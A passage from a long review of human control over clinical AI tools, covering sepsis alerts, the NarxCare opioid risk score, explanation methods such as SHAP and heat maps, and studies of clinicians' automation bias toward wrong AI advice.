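Hille and colleagues propose sorting the work into enabling control (making it possible), enacting control (carrying it out) and evaluating control (checking that it exists). They compare this to planning, implementing and evaluating a policy, except that the work goes round repeatedly and has no fixed order. For the invented sepsis alert, a hospital could assign the tasks like this:

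| Role | Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the alert separately in older patients, publishes the results, and shows on the screen which readings raised the score | Enabling |
| Procurement board | Sets the threshold, pays for enough night staff to allow ten minutes per alert, and asks for a "re-examine in an hour" button | Enabling |
| Ward doctor | Examines the patient and decides whether to treat | Enacting |
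| Nurse | Repeats the measurements, and calls the doctor about a patient who looks ill but has set off no alert | Enacting |
| Patient | Reports what the record leaves out, and accepts or refuses treatment | Enacting |
| Auditor | Compares alerts and overrides with what happened to the patients, and reports to the board and the developer | Evaluating |

Suppose the auditor finds that doctors dismiss nearly every alert for patients over 69 and are usually right to do so. The board can raise the alert threshold for that age group, which would spare the doctors some false alarms but miss more true cases, or ask the developer for a better model. Either choice changes what the night doctor has to do, so the auditor must check again.

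This works only if somebody has to act on the auditor's report. Hille and colleagues ask how evaluators should pass their findings back to the others, but leave the question open. The auditor should also not sit on the board that chose the threshold, because they would be reviewing their own decision.

The table makes it easier to see which task nobody is doing. A doctor may examine every patient carefully, but a hospital without an auditor won't know that. If too few doctors work at night, an auditor will keep finding the same failure every quarter.

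### The theoretical gap and the labelling gap

Hille and colleagues warn of two mistakes in using the concept of meaningful human control. The first, which they call the theoretical gap, is to cite it as a finished standard, although nobody has worked out when control counts as meaningful in health care. A hospital might write into its contract that a sepsis alert must be "under meaningful human control". The vendor could point to the dismiss button as proof, the doctors could answer that they have one minute per alert, and a patient's family could say that the alert does not account for her refusal of intensive treatment. The contract would not settle which of them was right. Hille and colleagues think a hospital has to decide this for each setting, starting from the rights and procedures that already apply there, such as consent and liability rules.

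The labelling gap arises when people treat the phrase "meaningful human control" as approval to use a system. For example, a board hears that clinicians control a tool and concludes that it may use the tool. Hille and colleagues argue that control and responsible use are separate judgements, so using a system can be irresponsible even when people control it.

They give no example, but the sepsis alert can serve as one. Checking the 144 alerts in the earlier table, at ten minutes each, takes 24 hours of a doctor's time and finds 24 cases of sepsis. If the hospital has one doctor at night, and those hours are taken from patients with chest pain, using the alert could do more harm than good even if the doctor checks carefully and makes every decision independently. The doctor controls the response to each alert, but the mistake would be the decision to run the alert with so few staff.

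### A risk score for pain patients

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio tie control more closely to responsible use, arguing that the tracking condition fails when others discount what patients or clinicians know. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when, for example, a doctor believes a woman's report of pain less because he thinks women exaggerate. Another kind is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to describe what is happening to them, as women with postpartum depression did before medicine recognised the condition.

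Their case is NarxCare, Bamboo Health's tool that American clinicians consult before they prescribe opioids. It calculates scores from prescription drug monitoring programmes, the databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs that nearly every US state keeps. According to the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), the scores run from 000 to 999, and a higher score means higher risk. In *About NarxCare*, a leaflet for patients, the company (then called Appriss Health) explains that a score rises with the dose and with the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Someone who gets very high doses from few prescribers and pharmacies can therefore score in the lower half of the range, while a patient with several specialists may score higher.

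KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes the case of Elizabeth Amirault, who has several painful conditions and was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement in 2022. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She thinks her operations and many doctors had raised her score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged because of a high score. Her record included her pet's medication.

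Sources disagree about how many states use NarxCare. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of over 20 statewide programmes, whereas *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives 52 of 54. They may be counting different things, because many programmes run their database on Bamboo Health's technology, and NarxCare is a separate product on top of it.

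Sources also disagree about what goes into NarxCare's scores. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio write that a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a pharmacy feed into them. They rely on Oliva's 2022 law review article *Dosing Discrimination*, which reports that the company concedes gathering court records and histories of sexual trauma. The 2019 product sheet says that data from outside the monitoring programmes "may include" criminal justice data. But Bamboo Health's *NarxCare ORS Overview* (2023) lists only data from those programmes as input to the overdose risk score. The product may have changed, or may differ between states. Outsiders can't easily tell, including patients who want to dispute a score.

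Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the overdose score from the company's published description, using prescription records from California and a national set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.75, while the rebuilt models reached between 0.01 and 0.32. This doesn't prove the company's figure wrong. The company trained its model on overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to predict treatment for opioid addiction or diagnosed opioid-related harm, and precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. They conclude that people outside the company cannot explain the difference.

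Officially, the clinician is in charge. Bamboo Health told KFF Health News that its tools should never replace physicians' decisions, and the patient leaflet includes a warning that the scores are not intended as a basis for any clinical decision. The company describes the overdose score as a prompt to look more closely at a patient's prescriptions, and acknowledges that it leaves out mental illness, other diseases and past overdoses. If clinicians used the score only as a prompt, Amirault's nurse practitioner would have looked at her prescriptions, seen the operations and asked about her pain.

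Clinicians have a reason not to override a high score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, following Oliva, report that doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and even the loss of their licence. KFF Health News describes a pain specialist in Michigan whose office the police raided in 2016 because of his prescribing. He lost his licence and faced criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him of all of them. He believes that data systems played a part in the case, though not necessarily the system discussed here. Doctors can override a high score, but only doing so puts them at risk. Fear of such a case therefore encourages them to agree with the score, as the bonus did at the hypothetical hospital.

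Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also consider this an injustice to clinicians, because it keeps their expertise from mattering. They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own measures of success, and trace the injustice to confusing these measures. If officials count fewer opioid prescriptions as success, the tool looks efficient even when patients in withdrawal become depressed or turn to illegal drugs.

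Few outsiders evaluate control over this tool. Wang and colleagues write that it reached clinics without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Inside Health Policy reports that when a non-profit group asked the FDA to recall the software, the agency refused, saying that a citizen petition cannot trigger enforcement, but promised to look into the matter.

### How a patient's account gets lost

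Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three mechanisms that keep patients' reasons out of the decision. For example, a hypothetical man with Crohn's disease might have a high score because a surgeon, a bowel specialist and an emergency doctor each prescribed him opioids in the past year.

Under the objectification constraint, the doctor treats the patient as a source of data rather than as someone who knows things. She reads his score and blood results but never asks why three people prescribed for him.

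Under the capacity constraint, the patient can no longer make his case. Several doctors have already turned him away, and he now doubts his own judgement and gives a muddled account. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw differently from boys because they have absorbed others' expectations, not because of biology.

Under the self-silencing constraint, the patient could explain himself well but chooses not to. He expects that mentioning three prescribers will sound like drug-seeking, so he says only that his pain is seven out of ten. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for cutting one's account down to what the listener seems able to take in.

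These mechanisms probably need different remedies. Requiring the doctor to hear the patient's history before opening the score would help with objectification. A patient who can no longer argue their case may need a relative or an advocate. A patient who chooses to stay silent needs reason to believe that a patient's explanation has changed a decision before. The last two problems are also hard for an auditor to find, because the notes will just show a patient who had little to add.

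The evidence for the three mechanisms is uneven. The evidence for objectification comes from patients' stories and some older interview studies, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Other studies found that clinicians cut the conversation short or did not tell patients what they had seen. But these studies, from 2014 to 2017, looked at clinicians' use of the monitoring programmes in general, and doctors disbelieved pain patients long before anyone scored them. For the other two mechanisms, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mainly argue, plausibly, that such software would make them worse.

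Hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use NarxCare, according to the company, so the man may get the same score wherever he seeks a second opinion.

Doubting a patient is not always unjust, since some people do misuse opioids and a doctor has good reason to check. It is unjust to believe a patient less than the evidence warrants. Even at 0.32, the best precision Wang and colleagues reached, about two in three flagged patients would not have the predicted outcome. A doctor who took such a flag as proof that the patient was lying would usually be wrong.

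### Control grounded in the purpose of medicine

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) start from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino's view that medicine has an internal morality. He held that medicine's duties follow from its purpose, the good of a sick person who has come for help, and that clinicians publicly commit to this purpose when they enter the profession.

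Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that software can help with the first two. The third takes practical wisdom, because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances. They conclude that only a clinician can take responsibility for applying knowledge to a particular person, responding to that person's suffering, and judging when a standard protocol doesn't fit.

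They derive five requirements:

- Clinicians can set a recommendation aside when it conflicts with their judgement or the patient's values.
- Departing from a recommendation is as easy as accepting it.
- Clinicians can understand enough about an output to see where it may not fit.
- Patients know when clinicians are using AI in their care, and what its limits are.
- Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use, while the institution decides which tools to buy.

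A sepsis alert that requires a written reason only when clinicians dismiss it would violate the second requirement, as would the legal pressure on opioid prescribers. When an institution's demand conflicts with a requirement, Omeljančiuk and colleagues want the institution to give way if its demand would prevent the clinician from acting as a moral agent.

The proposal protects clinicians from outside pressure better than it protects patients from clinicians. A doctor free of all outside pressure could still disbelieve the man with Crohn's disease. The proposal relies on dialogue to prevent this, but the capacity and self-silencing constraints can make dialogue fail. It also concentrates control in the clinician, a focus Hille and colleagues want to move away from. The purpose that justifies the clinician's authority also limits it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves say that it would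 be a failure of professional responsibility to decline, without justification, a tool that demonstrably reduces errors.

### The tool or the treatment?

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue, as a consequence of their fifth requirement, that a patient's right to consent to a treatment should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of tools. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, by contrast, want patients to have control over medical AI, though they concede that a patient's testimony may matter less in radiology.

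For a scan, it is probably enough for the patient to have control over the treatment. Software marks a spot on a lung image, a radiologist checks it, and the patient decides with a doctor whether to have a biopsy. The patient knows little that would help the radiologist read the image, and loses nothing by leaving the choice of software to the radiologist.

The woman with the sepsis alert can refuse antibiotics without having any say over the alert's threshold, but she also needs someone to ask her what the score leaves out before acting on it.

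The man with Crohn's disease needs more than a choice of treatment. Consent allows him to refuse a treatment that his doctor offers but not to demand one that the doctor withholds, so it does not help him if the doctor reads his score and decides not to offer opioids. He needs to see the score, correct errors in the record behind it, and have a clinician reconsider the decision in light of his explanation. The woman whose record included her pet's medication needed the same.

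A patient needs control over the tool only when clinicians use its output to decide which options to offer, or when the patient knows something important that the data leave out. Even then, a right to challenge one's own score need not include a right to switch the software off. An opioid monitoring programme, for example, would achieve little if people who misuse opioids could opt out.

Patients' control over their data complicates this division. A patient who can forbid all use of her record can stop a tool from being used in her care, which gives her the veto that Omeljančiuk and colleagues reject. A hospital could instead let her refuse the use of her record for training future models while still using it for her own care. That would meet part of what Braun and colleagues want, but it would not give her a general right to decide what others infer from her data.

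Hille and colleagues point out that people also differ in how much control they want. Researchers in kidney transplant care have begun to measure how patients experience decisions that involve an AI decision-support tool.

Thresholds and the choice of data affect every patient, so no single patient should set them. Patients could instead have seats on the procurement board. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that this can also fail, because designers may invite patients to speak and then keep only what fits their own view of the problem. If patients on the board say that seeing several specialists is a normal part of being ill, but the number of prescribers still raises the score, the board should at least have to tell them why.

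## What a clinician must know to judge a recommendation

The night doctor who sees a score of 41 needs to know three things to judge it: how often the alert is right and in which patients, which items in the woman's record raised her score, and what information about her the software does not have.

### One alert and three possible errors

Suppose that in patients over 69 the invented alert has the 67.8% specificity that Tuttle and colleagues found for Epic's model, and still catches 60% of cases. Of these older patients, 4% develop sepsis, so among 1,000 of them the alert fires correctly for 24 and falsely for 309. About one alert in fourteen is correct, compared with one in six across all ages. A doctor who knows this won't treat a 71-year-old because of the score alone. But the figure is the same for all 333 patients with an alert, so the doctor can't use it to determine whether this woman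 is one of the 24.

Next, suppose the box lists what raised her score, first her white cell count and then a pulse of 104. The doctor counts her pulse at the wrist and gets 76. The 104 belongs to the patient in the next bed, and someone entered it in her record by mistake. The alert's accuracy figures would not have helped the doctor find this mistake.

The white cell count is correct, but the woman has been taking her own steroid tablets, which nobody has entered in the record. Steroids can raise the white cell count without any infection. The list of reasons can't include the tablets, because it contains only data that the model received. The doctor finds out by asking her what she takes. Steroids can also suppress a fever, so the tablets don't rule out sepsis, and the doctor still has to examine the wound.

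### How software produces an explanation

The list in the box is a feature-importance display. A model made of many small decision trees doesn't contain such a list, so separate software has to construct one after the model computes the score. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, the most common tools for this in medicine are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose the average patient scores 18 and only two items set this woman apart. With her pulse and an average white cell count, the model would give 24. With her white cell count and an average pulse, it would give 26. With both, it gives 41. The software adds the items in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

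| Order | Pulse adds | White cell count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | 24 − 18 = 6 | 41 − 24 = 17 |
| White cell count first | 41 − 26 = 15 | 26 − 18 = 8 |
| Average | 10.5 | 12.5 |

The two averages add up to 23, the difference between her score and the average patient's. Twenty items can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so the software uses shortcuts or a sample of them.

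The display is easy to misread. A doctor who learns that the pulse reading was wrong might subtract its 10.5 points from 41 and get 30.5, which is still above the alert threshold of 30. With an average pulse, however, the model would give 26 and no alert. Nine of the 23 points came from the combination of the two readings, which a list of separate contributions does not show.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

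For an X-ray or scan, the explanation is usually a heat map laid over the image. The simplest kind is a saliency map, which *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* describes as giving the importance of each pixel. The software calculates how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM instead uses a late stage of the neural network, after it has reduced the image to a set of coarse grids, often 7 by 7 cells. Each grid responds to some visual pattern. The software weights each grid by how strongly it pushes up the score for, say, pneumonia, adds the grids together, and stretches the result over the X-ray. With a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the picture, so the map is less precise than its smooth colours suggest.

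Both kinds of display can look sensible when the model is wrong, because they show what affected the score, not what is wrong with the patient. Pain and infection can both raise the pulse, and the display would list "pulse" in either case. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns developers that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. A heat map shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not how the model interpreted it. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the model has correctly identified pneumonia or that it has mistaken fluid from heart failure for pneumonia. The display may also misrepresent the model, and a doctor can't tell that by looking at it.

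### Explain each output, or test the tool?

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues compare decision-support tools with laboratory tests. Doctors know the chemical reactions behind a blood test, but they can't explain why a particular sample gave the value it did. AI tools can show both which inputs matter to the model in general and which ones mattered for a particular patient. Amann and colleagues think the general explanation may be enough for some uses, while others need the individual explanation to protect patients.

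Amann and colleagues argue that even a well-tested tool makes mistakes. Some are random, while others are systematic and affect patients who differ from those in the training data. When a doctor and a tool disagree, the doctor can try to work out which of them is wrong by checking whether the reasons for the tool's recommendation make clinical sense. They concede that this helps mostly with systematic errors, because random ones are much harder to spot. They fear that without reasons, doctors will follow the tool simply to avoid having to defend themselves. A tool built to maximise survival may also suit a patient badly if she cares more about relief from suffering, and she can't discover the mismatch if nobody can tell her what the tool weighs.

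Explanations have exposed faults in some clinical models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit strongly predicted death. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. They argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before a tool reaches patients. In the Mount Sinai case, however, the first sign of trouble was that the model performed far worse on X-rays from elsewhere, and a closer look at the model then revealed the cause.

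People who would rather rely on testing point out that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate one would have made.

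The two sides also read one well-known case differently. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The patients with asthma did better because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of opaque models think this shows why doctors must be able to see how a model reaches its predictions. Those who favour testing reply that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care. They say it would become dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who could do without intensive care, a different task that nobody had tested it for. Amann and colleagues accept that much of medicine rests on experience alone, but they don't think this excuses doctors from giving an explanation when one is available.

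Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the case for testing a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a tool's output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this can come from four sources:

- comparison of the software's results with known solutions and with real data
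- checks that the results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor then needs a reason to believe the explaining program, which may be just as opaque as the first. They would still accept explanations as further evidence that a tool is reliable.

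They argue that a clinician can be justified in believing a prediction without yet being justified in choosing a treatment. In their example, a reliable tool predicts sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, for safety. Another waits for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, but the choice between treating and waiting depends on how to weigh the risks, which neither a better accuracy figure nor a heat map would settle.

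Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are more sceptical about explanations of individual results. They describe how the available methods can fail when doctors use them to make decisions about one patient. They recommend rigorous testing, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman and a colleague find the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

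*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, against sceptics, that even an approximate explanation can make a clinician and a tool more accurate together. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians bad advice and seeing whether the explanation helps them reject it.

### Biased models with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in JAMA in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause.

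The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73% on the first two cases, which came without AI. Six cases came with AI ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps along with the ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

The biased models had obvious faults. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of this model's heat maps for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlights features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density.

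| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). They may have helped a little, but even the top of that range is well short of the full loss. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

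Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the faults obvious and had expected participants to notice them. She has suggested that participants may have missed them because a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is meant to show and what the particular one in front of them shows. Someone who sees a highlighted collarbone has to realise that the colour marks what the model based its diagnosis on, that bones reveal age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

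The study was an online survey, so participants couldn't examine the patient, for example by listening to the chest. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 34. But the result is still a serious problem for the argument from systematic error, because explanations should be most useful for catching this kind of error. A plain warning that the model gave too many false alarms in patients over 80 might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

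Explanations that don't help clinicians catch errors can still make them look as if they were in control. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that an explanation can create a false impression that people subject to an algorithm's decision have control, which designers could use to shift blame onto them. A hospital could similarly blame a doctor for a mistake by pointing out that the heat map had been on the screen.

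### Newer experiments and written reasons

Later evidence gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant, and because the neurosurgeons worked in that order, some of the overall improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

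Another of the eight studies tested counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to reach a different answer. The 118 participants understood and trusted these more than two other kinds of explanation, but they weren't medical experts.

A language model can put the reasons into sentences, so the doctor does not have to interpret a heat map. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind, AICare, and tested it with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, as reported in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare plots a patient's risk over time, lists the most influential risk factors, and compares the patient with others. A language model then turns the main findings into a short written recommendation. Each clinician worked on cases with and without the tool.

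With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence may help a hesitant doctor act on a correct diagnosis, but it could also make a wrong one harder to give up. Sixteen people are too few to detect a small change in accuracy. The clinicians also had all four features at once, so the experiment can't show what the written text contributed.

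Senior clinicians looked further into the data, challenged the tool's logic more often, and took slightly longer over their cases. Junior clinicians used the tool mainly to structure their own analysis and checked it less, although they may have had the most need to check it.

Durán and Jongsma's objection also applies to written reasons. In AICare, one model estimates the risk and another writes about it, so a fluent paragraph could misdescribe the calculation. Researchers could test whether clinicians notice by keeping the advice and corrupting the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the factors, had experts remove any combination that could be clinically plausible, and didn't tell the physicians that the explanations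 were faulty. If doctors are as willing to follow a dose with scrambled reasons as one with real reasons, the reasons are reassuring them but not helping them judge the dose.

Tests on real patients are even rarer. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* found few prospective studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors.

### What documentation and local testing can add

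A doctor has to learn how often scores like the one shown are wrong from the product's documentation and from tests in the hospital, because an explanation of a single score cannot provide that information. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask about a tool, including whether developers studied patients like theirs, what happens when the model is wrong, and how the developers defined the outcome it predicts.

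Clinicians can easily overlook how developers defined the condition a model predicts. Suppose the developers of a sepsis alert counted a patient as septic from the moment a doctor ordered antibiotics. The model would then have learned partly to predict when doctors order antibiotics, including for patients who turn out not to be infected. A clinician could not discover this from an alert that listed only pulse and white cell count as its reasons.

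Documentation can also list every input. A doctor who knows that the alert uses only drugs entered in the hospital's record has a reason to ask about tablets from home. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* treats anticipating how a model will behave and recognising how it may fail as skills that clinicians need. Clinicians can use a list of inputs to practise both.

The vendor's figures may not hold in another hospital. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital can check by running a tool for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

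Small numbers limit what a silent run can show. Suppose it covers 300 patients over 69, and 12 of them develop sepsis. If the alert correctly does not fire for 195 of the other 288, its specificity is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 73%, which is precise enough to act on. If it catches 7 of the 12 septic patients, its sensitivity is 58%, but the interval runs from about 28% to 85%. The hospital would know how often the alert fires for patients without sepsis, but would have only a rough idea of how many cases it misses. To get a better estimate, it would have to test for longer or pool its results with other hospitals.

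A doctor answering an alert at two in the morning can't stop to read a manual, so the alert itself should include the most useful findings. It could state that about one in fourteen alerts for patients over 69 at this hospital is correct, and that the score doesn't account for drugs brought from home. Neither statement would have shown that the pulse reading came from the patient in the next bed, so it is still worth listing the reasons for the alert to prompt the doctor to check the readings.

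## Accepting wrong advice and losing the skill to spot it

A list of reasons beside a score may prompt a doctor to check the patient's pulse, but the doctor can still accept a wrong score. Checking can also do harm, because the doctor may reject a correct recommendation. The net effect of a clinician's review on errors depends on how often doctors accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

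### Two rates and a threshold

Clinicians rely on a tool appropriately when they accept nearly all of its correct advice and reject nearly all of its wrong advice. Automation bias makes them reject less of the wrong advice, and distrust of the tool makes them accept less of the correct advice.

Suppose a tool gives advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong with probability *p* = 10%, so 100 recommendations are wrong and 900 are right. Clinicians who accepted everything would make 100 errors. Now suppose they review each recommendation, and they accept *a* = 95% of the correct ones and reject *r* = 30% of the wrong ones. They reject 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations, which leaves 70 errors, but they also reject 45 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 115 errors, 15 more than if they had accepted everything.

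Per case, review prevents *p* × *r* errors and adds (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*). It therefore beats blind acceptance only if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

With *p* at 10% and *a* at 95%, *r* must exceed 45%. The required *r* rises as tools improve, and if only 5% of the advice is wrong, it must exceed 95%. If 2% is wrong, a clinician who caught every wrong recommendation would prevent 20 errors per 1,000 cases but add 49 by rejecting correct advice. Reviewing a very accurate tool therefore reduces errors only if the clinician hardly ever rejects correct advice.

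This calculation assumes that rejecting advice reverses the outcome. That holds for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken. When there are several possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. If only 60% of rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer, *r* would have to exceed 75% in the example above. Rejecting correct advice may also do no harm, for instance if a second antibiotic works as well as the recommended one.

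The calculation also counts all errors equally, which matters a lot for the invented sepsis alert. Of its 144 alerts, 120 are false. A doctor who dismisses all the false alerts and 80% of the correct ones makes about 19 errors, compared with 120 for a doctor who treats every flagged patient. But those 19 errors are untreated cases of sepsis. If missing one case is worse than giving about six needless courses of antibiotics, treating every flagged patient would be better.

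A third assumption is that *a* and *r* stay the same when *p* changes, although clinicians may become less watchful if a tool is rarely wrong. The count also leaves out review time and patients who refuse a correct recommendation for their own reasons. Finally, the test compares review only with blind acceptance, so clinicians can fail it and still make fewer errors than they would without the tool.

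### Radiologists who got wrong suggestions

To measure *r*, researchers need wrong advice, and the simplest way to get it is to plant it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote suggestions that appeared beside the images, and the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

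*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience. The last column below is calculated from those results.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

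Somebody who copied every suggestion would have made 12 errors. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only just.

Radiologists probably did worse in this study than they would on a normal working day, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than from a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard enough that radiologists would have misjudged them unaided.

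A smaller experiment did include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. The AI gave wrong advice by leaving these cancers unmarked, just as the sepsis alert does by not firing for the 16 septic patients it misses.

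Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Wrong advice presumably misled some radiologists in the trial too, but correct advice helped more often.

### Doctors who got wrong answers from a language model

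A language model gives a diagnosis with an argument for it, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category is a single number. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a randomised trial of how doctors respond when a model's argument is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

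Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

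As Sánchez points out, everybody in this trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors with 20 hours of training were still clearly susceptible to wrong advice. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Its 72 participants also had AI training, and those who saw accuracy warnings beside the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The doctors without warnings were therefore missing errors they could have caught.

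A physician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients while a tool listened and suggested diagnoses. In a random selection of the consultations, the tool still produced suggestions but the physicians could not see them. The researchers used the tool's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

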